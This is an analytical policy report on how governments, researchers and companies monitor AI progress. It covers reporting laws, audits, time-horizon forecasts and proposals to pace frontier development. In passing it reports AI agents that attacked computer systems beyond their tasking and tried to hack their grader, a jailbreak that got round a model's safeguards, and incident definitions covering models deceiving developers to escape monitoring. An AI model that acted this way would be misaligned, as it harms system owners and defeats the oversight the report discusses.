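The European Commission divides the work between two bodies. Its AI Office, which began work in 2024, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, started AI Watch in 2018 to track the development, uptake and effects of AI in Europe. AI Watch relied on sources such as company data, research papers and national strategies. Unlike the AI Office, it had no legal power to inspect models. If the Commission combined tracking with enforcement, it could publish trends based on evidence that no outside researcher can obtain.

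China's best-documented arrangement is a register of generative AI services kept by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Since August 2023, companies offering services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and file details with the regulator. It had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. That figure gives some idea of how quickly companies bring products to the public, but not of how capable the products are. The rules do not cover systems that a company develops and uses only internally.

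Several Chinese research bodies also formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in early 2025, partly to work with institutes like Britain's. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks. Outsiders still know much more about what Chinese companies have to file than about what officials learn from the filings.

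### The OECD and two scientific reports

The OECD can get governments to use the same definitions, but it cannot inspect companies. Besides its capability ratings and incident monitor, it keeps a database of AI policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, with entries such as *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). It also publishes AI developers' answers to a voluntary questionnaire on how they manage risks. Using the same questions makes the answers easier to compare, but nobody checks every reply.

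The *International AI Safety Report* began at the summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 30 countries nominate experts to advise on it. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates in between.

The UN created its own panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. The panel first met in person in Madrid in April 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. The report covers seven areas, from AI science to human rights, and its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Delegations had five days to read it before governments discussed AI in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The panel plans short briefs on fast-moving issues, and its next annual report will inform the governments' second meeting in New York in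 May 2027.

People often compare these efforts with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments created in 1988. The IPCC also reviews existing research rather than doing its own. It finished its fifth assessment in 2014 and its sixth in 2023. An equally slow AI panel would be of little use, since a report on AI from nine years ago would predate GPT-2.

The IPCC is slow partly because government delegates approve its summary for policymakers line by line. This gives the findings political weight, since governments cannot easily disown a summary they have approved. The *International AI Safety Report* gives its writers the final say over its content, which makes it faster to produce and protects it from diplomatic bargaining. But governments have less reason to feel bound by a text they did not approve. The UN panel has a formal audience in the General Assembly,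 but the United States, home to most frontier developers, voted against the appointment of the panel's members.

The larger difference is that climate scientists can use measurements from public weather stations and satellites, while much of the best evidence on AI belongs to a few companies. A scientific panel cannot review what those companies have not disclosed, and faster reports would not solve this. Governments could help by allowing their testing institutes to share results with both groups of authors, in confidence if necessary.

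### Stanford, Epoch AI and METR

Private groups do much of the regular monitoring. Stanford's AI Index covers the widest range of subjects, including robots, research, investment and law, but it comes out only once a year. Its sponsors have included AI companies such as Google and OpenAI. Most of its data come from other organisations, so readers can check many of its figures against the originals.

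Epoch AI updates its estimates as new information arrives and publishes its methods in detail. It relies mainly on donors but also does some commissioned work. Contributors to the FrontierMath benchmark learned late that OpenAI had funded it, which shows why a monitoring group should disclose who paid for a benchmark before publishing scores from it.

METR has the deepest access of the three, because some developers let its staff examine internal evidence. It does not take payment from these developers for evaluations, which removes one conflict of interest. But its access depends on an invitation, and a company that expects a bad result can decline to give one, so the developers METR examines may not be typical.

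Governments get a lot of information cheaply from these groups but cannot rely on their work continuing. A donor can change priorities, and a good evaluator can take a better-paid job at a company they used to assess. Public contracts for particular data series would make the work more secure. To avoid repeating OTA's experience, governments could fund these series for several years at a time and from more than one source.

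### What companies must report

The EU, California and New York have passed laws that entitle officials to some information. The laws differ in how quickly a company must report a serious incident and what happens if it does not.

| | EU AI Act | California's 2025 law | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | AI Office | State Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
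| Deadline | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The EU's law provides the most access. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the compute threshold for systemic risk. It must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and keep technical documents ready for the AI Office. The Commission can demand more information, run its own tests on the model and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. A voluntary code of practice adds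 deadlines for incident reports, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

California relies more on publication. Large frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Of the requirements in the three laws, this one comes closest to covering the models that staff use months before the public does. But the summaries do not measure the pace of progress, and the law does not require a company to report how much faster its research has become.

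The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. California's law covers events such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. An intrusion like the Medicare breach in Australia, which had only minor direct effects, might not qualify. Officials who want to notice a worsening trend need reports of minor cases too, because there are far more of them, which is why aviation regulators collect reports of near misses.

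### What older laws allow

Regulators can also use general powers that legislators granted long before modern AI. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate AI companies because it enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

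Subpoenas are a poor way to track progress, although they can produce internal documents that a company would never volunteer. Investigators ask what went wrong in a particular period, companies answer through lawyers, and much of the material may stay confidential for years. The FTC's power under section 6(b) of the FTC Act suits monitoring better. It lets the agency order companies to answer detailed questions for a general study, without suspecting any of them of an offence. In 2025 the FTC used this power to ask seven companies about companion chatbots. It could use similar orders to ask every frontier developer the same questions each year about internal use of AI.

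### Redactions and dismissals

An evaluator with access can still lose control of what the public learns, as happened when Anthropic redacted METR's assessment. California's law has somewhat better rules on redaction for the documents it requires. Developers may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. A state investigator could then compare the full and redacted versions. The rule does not cover reports METR writes under private agreements, but evaluators could ask for similar terms.

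Evaluators also need employees who will speak frankly to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

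Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers disclosed and what they had permission to share. A company may need to dismiss someone who leaks sensitive material, but the dismissal may frighten colleagues who have done nothing wrong. METR's work at Anthropic relied partly on staff interviews, which are much less useful if employees are unsure what they may say.

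Written agreements could specify which staff may talk to an evaluator and about what, and name a neutral person to settle disputes before anyone loses a job. The law does not currently provide these protections. California protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable managers, but it does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR.

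### The calls of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

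The promise of testing adds little for companies that already give British and American evaluators access to their models. Shared alerts could be more valuable, since Australia's government did not learn of the Medicare breach for three months. But without a reporting deadline, a company could report just as late and still claim to have kept its promise.

Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Oversight would go well beyond the UN panel's current role of summarising evidence. An overseer would need access to models or company records, and only national governments can grant that by law. The United States and China matter most because most frontier developers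 are there. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade them.

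## What monitoring has changed, and how fast it must be

It is hard to tell whether monitoring has improved decisions, because most decisions have several causes and officials rarely explain which figure they relied on. The evidence is strongest when officials cite a particular measurement in their decision, or when people who received a result acted differently from similar people who did not receive it.

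### Face recognition

In the 2018 Gender Shades audit, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well commercial software could tell whether a face was a man's or a woman's. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

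Later that year Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test and added two companies. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

By the second audit, the three companies from the first had all improved, while the two newcomers, Amazon and Kairos, did about as badly as the others had at the start. This suggests the first audit made a difference, and Whittlestone and Clark record that IBM updated its systems in direct response. The comparison is not conclusive, because nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos earlier. The second audit also used the same photographs, so a company could have tuned its software to them.

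Gender Shades tested software that guesses a person's gender, whereas police forces want software that matches a face to a name. In 2019, NIST, the US standards institute, tested 189 matching algorithms from 99 developers. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

Within four days in June 2020, IBM announced that it was leaving the general face recognition business, Amazon stopped selling its software to the police for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to them until a national law regulated the technology. This was six months after the NIST report and about two weeks after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis. The protests over the killing are a likelier cause than the report, but the companies' critics would have had a weaker case without the audits.

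The effect on legislators is mixed. San Francisco banned its city agencies from using face recognition in May 2019, seven months before NIST published its results, so the results cannot have prompted it. A bill in Congress to stop federal agencies from using the technology did not pass in 2020.

Virginia provides the clearest link between a measurement and a rule. Its 2022 law lets local police use a facial recognition algorithm only if it has found at least 98% of true matches in a NIST test, with minimal variation between demographic groups. The law relaxed a near-ban from 2021, and legislators may have felt able to do this because a trusted test existed. The law sets no numerical limit on false matches, where NIST had found the largest demographic disparities.

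### Two models withdrawn after three days

Officials acted much faster in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. The models had been on sale for three days, according to *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026).

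Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of its national security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration that used the technique to find a few minor, known software flaws, and it found that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

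The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Customers began to regain access the next day. Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that screens for misuse and blocks the technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

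The finding almost certainly caused the withdrawal, because the order came first and Anthropic had no other reason to disable models it had just launched. It is less clear that a government evaluation produced the finding. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, as part of thousands of hours of testing. The launch went ahead even though, according to one peer, the British institute had found ways round the safeguards. American officials could act on the later finding within days because they already had power over exports.

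### Fake video

The trend toward convincing fake video was clear for years before governments responded. From 2014, computer-generated faces became more realistic each year, and researchers published their methods. By 2017 they also had a standard measure of realism, the Fréchet inception distance, which falls as the statistics of generated pictures get closer to those of real ones.

Whittlestone and Clark argue that governments could have followed this research and considered its implications long before the technology spread. But fake videos surprised officials when they began to circulate in late 2017. Virginia and California passed the first state laws against some uses in 2019, and Congress did not pass a national law against fake intimate images until 2025.

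Nobody can prove that better monitoring would have led to an earlier law. A score for image quality does not show who will misuse the images or how, and officials who saw it might still have waited. Nobody had decided what score should lead to action or who should act.

### How much warning a trend gives

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions with Treebeard, the creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. The length of tasks that AI can complete, its time horizon, makes it possible to put rough numbers on the mismatch:

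lead time = doubling time × log₂(threshold / current level) − reporting delay − decision delay

The logarithm gives the number of doublings between the current level and the threshold. A negative result means AI reaches the threshold before the government is ready.

Suppose a government wants a rule in force before AI can complete tasks that take a person 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work. In March 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. Going from 16 to 160 hours takes 3.3 doublings. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months, down from seven. Starting from 16 hours, AI would reach the threshold in about 13 months at the faster rate or 23 months at the slower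 one.

If the government relies on a yearly report, it could learn of a development up to 12 months late. Another year of rule-making brings the total delay to as much as 24 months. In that case, the rule would arrive about 11 months late at the faster rate, and nearly a month late even at the slower one.

The starting level was also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The next table shows when AI would reach 160 hours from different starting levels in March 2026, before subtracting any delays.

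| Starting level | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.2 | 17 months (August 2027) | 30 months (September 2028) |
| 16 hours | 3.3 | 13 months (April 2027) | 23 months (February 2028) |
| 55 hours | 1.5 | 6 months (September 2026) | 11 months (February 2027) |

Uncertainty about the level alone moves the date by almost 11 months at the faster rate and 19 months at the slower one. The earliest date in the table has already passed. By November 2026 the best models could complete tasks of about 40 hours, so 55 hours was probably too high an estimate for March, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. Reaching 160 hours would take two more doublings, or about seven months at the recent rate of 3.6 months each, so AI would get there around June 2027.

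AI has also improved faster than its developers expected. When Anthropic published its estimate, it thought AI might manage week-long tasks in 2027 if the trend held, but in METR's November results the best models were already at about that level. The formula assumes a constant doubling time. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before, going from 16 to 160 hours takes less than 12 months instead of the 13 the formula gives.

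A government can run the calculation backwards to find out when it should have started work on a rule. If delays total 24 months and AI's time horizon doubles every four months, the horizon doubles six times, growing 64-fold, before the rule takes effect. For the rule to take effect by the time AI can do 160-hour tasks, work would have to begin when the best models could do tasks of two and a half hours (160/64). That is close to the time horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

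Shorter delays help a great deal. If the government published figures every three months and could decide within another three, AI would go through only one and a half doublings in the meantime, and work could begin at about 57 hours. Publishing figures often is easier than deciding quickly, because decisions that require new legislation take so long. The EU took about three years to go from a proposed AI Act to an adopted one, while the American government used an existing power to restrict Fable 5 three days after its launch. Legislators can shorten the decision delay by passing a law early that gives officials a power they can use only once a threshold is crossed.

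### False alarms and missed alarms

An indicator can produce a false alarm, in which officials act against a danger that does not exist, or a missed alarm, in which a real danger goes undetected. Changing the threshold usually makes one of these errors rarer and the other more common.

Suppose a regulator tests 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous. With a low threshold, the test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. The regulator catches nine dangerous models and misses one, but raises 19 false alarms. With a higher threshold, the test flags 60% of the dangerous models and 2% of the safe ones. The regulator raises only about four false alarms, but misses four dangerous models. The low threshold is better if missing a dangerous model does more than about five times as much harm as a false alarm.

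In the low-threshold example, the test is right about 90% of the time, but two-thirds of its alarms are false because few of the models are dangerous. Officials who expect every alarm to be real may lose confidence in a test that is working as it should, and developers will quickly point out its mistakes.

The Fable 5 order may have been a false alarm. If Anthropic's account is right, other models could already find everything the jailbreak revealed, and customers lost access for about 18 days. But the government may have known something that it did not put in the letter. The new classifier does not settle the question, because blocking the technique was the condition for selling the models again, and Anthropic would have had good reason to do it even if the alarm was false.

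Missed alarms are harder to study because the evidence that would reveal them is missing. Barnett argues that nobody knows how to predict a model's capabilities before it is trained, or how to measure whether a system could drive dangerous AI research by itself. A threshold could therefore be set at the wrong level, or on the wrong test, without anyone knowing until after AI had crossed it.

Setting thresholds in advance at least prevents developers and officials from moving them when the result is inconvenient. To work, the rule also has to specify what happens when a measurement is uncertain, as the dispute over whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold shows. Based on the table of time horizons, and assuming a four-month doubling time, a rule that applied when the top of METR's interval reached 160 hours would take effect in September 2026, while one that applied only when the bottom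 reached 160 hours would take effect in August 2027.

The choice of success rate can matter nearly as much. For a typical model, the 80% horizon may be only a fifth of the 50% horizon. In that case, AI would need another 2.3 doublings, or about nine more months, to reach 160 hours at 80% success.

Using several thresholds, with a stronger response at each, can limit the damage from both kinds of error. A developer whose model reaches a time horizon of 40 hours might have to accept more testing, which does little harm if the alarm is false. Stopping a release could require a higher score and a second kind of evidence, such as a demonstration that the model can carry out a real attack.

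### What people mean by pacing

Pacing means controlling when developers build AI systems above a given level of capability. It demands more of monitoring than any other use does, because officials have to measure unreleased models, judge how fast developers are moving, and check that they have slowed down.

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were asking for the ability to slow development, so someone could sign without believing that it should slow yet.

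Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, has pointed out that pacing has no agreed meaning. Two of its best-known advocates use the term differently. In *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses it to mean moderating when AI above a specified capability level is developed in a country or worldwide. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, Amodei uses it to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm this. He says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

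These definitions could lead to different decisions about the same company. If a developer finished its safety work in a week and outside evaluators approved the work, it seems the developer could continue under Amodei's definition, but a government might still make it wait under the AI Futures Project's. A promise to "pace the frontier" therefore commits a politician to very little until someone adds a measure, a limit and a date.

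### Why Amodei changed position

Amodei thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. By September 2026, Amodei had come to believe that an extra year or two spent on making models safe could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

The essay gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause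 hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

This is reasonable evidence that information about the pace of AI influenced a powerful executive. But it is Amodei's own account, and the essay gives the pace and the incident as joint reasons, so nobody can tell whether the pace alone would have been enough. The information also came mostly from inside the industry. A government that relied on yearly reports would have learned of a change that happened that summer too late to respond in September.

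Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

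Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. David Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale.

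The objection about penalties is a good one, because an evaluator invited by a company can discover that the company broke a commitment but cannot fine it or stop a training run. Publicity may still have some effect, as it seems to have had on the companies in the Gender Shades audit. But those companies could correct their software without giving up much, while an AI developer that slowed down could lose its lead.

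### Four ways to pace development

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already force companies to slow down with little preparation. It sets out four options and recommends starting with the simplest. It calls its proposals tentative, and the numbers in them are examples.

| Option | Rule for companies | What monitors have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving frontier models, for example by using all compute to serve outside users | How companies use their compute |
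| Compute shares | Use at least 70% of compute to serve outside users and 25% for safety research, and publish that research | Compute use, plus capability scores to show whether the shares need changing |
| Limit on research automation | Use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to automate AI research | Training dates, and which models do which work |
| Risk limit | Keep the risk of existential catastrophe below 1% a month | Independent estimates of each company's risk |

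The shares in the second option would leave companies at most 5% of their compute for everything else, including training more capable models. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results, so auditors would not have to decide whether a project was really about safety. A company has little reason to divert safety compute to improving its models if rivals can read the results. The government would also track capability with a measure such as Epoch's index, preferably with some private tests, and adjust the shares if progress remained too fast.

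The nine-month limit is easier to check because a training date is easier to establish than a level of capability. Its effect depends on the pace of progress. If the best models gain 14 points a year on Epoch's index, researchers would have to use models about 10 points behind the latest ones. At the 29 points a year estimated for Anthropic, the gap would be about 22 points.

Lifland and colleagues think the risk limit would be the best system if governments could run it well, because it targets risk directly. Companies could advance when they had strong evidence of safety, and would have a reason to choose safer methods even if they were less efficient. But a company that stayed just below a limit of 1% a month for a year would run a total risk of about 11%. Nobody can yet measure this risk well enough to distinguish 1% from 2%, and the group accepts that subjective assessments would make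 the system vulnerable to incompetent or malicious officials.

### Anthropic's delay

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November as a follow-up to the September essay, proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI research automation, and pacing. Governments could block a model's release, or its training and use inside a company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. A defined procedure would protect companies from arbitrary or secret decisions. Anthropic received an order without specific reasons in June, which shows why a developer would want such a procedure.

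The essay also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. As quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, including better protection of the model's weights. No safety or security incident prompted the decision.

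The delay clearly shows a developer slowing part of its work, but it is weaker evidence that monitoring works. Amodei does not name a measurement or threshold that triggered the delay. Anthropic chose the standard, judged that it fell short, and decided how long to wait.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Researchers can keep looking for better methods, and the training run will presumably benefit from whatever they find.

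Amodei calls the same delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both descriptions can be right, since six weeks may erase much of Anthropic's lead over a rival and still barely affect when dangerous capabilities arrive. The estimate also leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. If the company uses it to make the weights much harder to steal, the delay could reduce risk by more than the estimate of two or three days suggests.

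The AI Futures Project expects more from waiting periods, during which a developer may not use a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei suggests a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days at first, and Anthropic will try 14 days voluntarily. These are the group's median estimates of how far each would push back two later milestones:

| Waiting period | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
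|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

A waiting period has more effect than a single delay because it applies to each new model and so slows every round in which AI helps to improve AI. The figures for 60 to 90 days generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. They come from a model of AI research and are very uncertain, and nobody has tested that model against a real waiting period. Anthropic's experiment could provide a first check if its embedded evaluators recorded how research speed changed.

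Even the longer periods fall well short of what Lifland thinks is necessary. The group believes that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress, and that the United States does not have a long enough lead over China to slow down alone for that long. It recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and trying hard to negotiate an international agreement. If negotiations failed, it would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without falling behind China.

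Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Anthropic has said it would slow down or pause if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. But training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and whoever continued in secret could take the lead. Negotiators therefore need to work out verification before they reach an agreement.

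### The case against slowing down

The Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, by Daniel Castro, argues that the case for slowing down depends too much on speculation. It responds to warnings from Anthropic researchers, one of whom put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Castro replies that no such event has occurred, so there is no record from which to calculate a probability, and that no model can derive one from current capabilities.

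Several things would have to go wrong in succession. An AI system would need to become far more capable, acquire goals that conflict with human interests, gain enough autonomy and resources, escape detection and overcome every remaining obstacle. Researchers have demonstrated parts of this sequence in controlled settings, but Castro sees little evidence that the whole sequence will happen in the real world. Earlier fears of self-replicating nanomachines, or of a particle collider making a black hole that would swallow the Earth, did not come true.

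The criticism of the 10% figure is fair, but a lack of data does not make the probability low. Physicists could rule out disaster at the collider partly because cosmic rays had been producing similar collisions for billions of years. There is no comparable natural experiment for highly capable AI. Extinction is also not the only reason for pacing. Amodei fears an attack on computers across the internet, and if that were reasonably likely, it would be enough to justify some delay.

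Castro also argues that more capable AI could make AI safer. It could find security flaws, test safeguards and help researchers understand how models work, so holding it back would also hold back the tools for controlling it. This objection is stronger against a pause than against a waiting period, during which a developer could use a new model for safety research but not to build its successor. But the two kinds of research overlap, since a better method for understanding models may also help a company make them more capable.

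Castro supports testing, monitoring and alignment research, so the disagreement with Amodei is mostly about whether these can keep up without a slowdown. Better data could narrow that disagreement. The argument for slowing down would weaken if embedded evaluators found that each new model sped up safety research at least as much as capabilities research, but extra time would be worth more if safety research kept falling behind.
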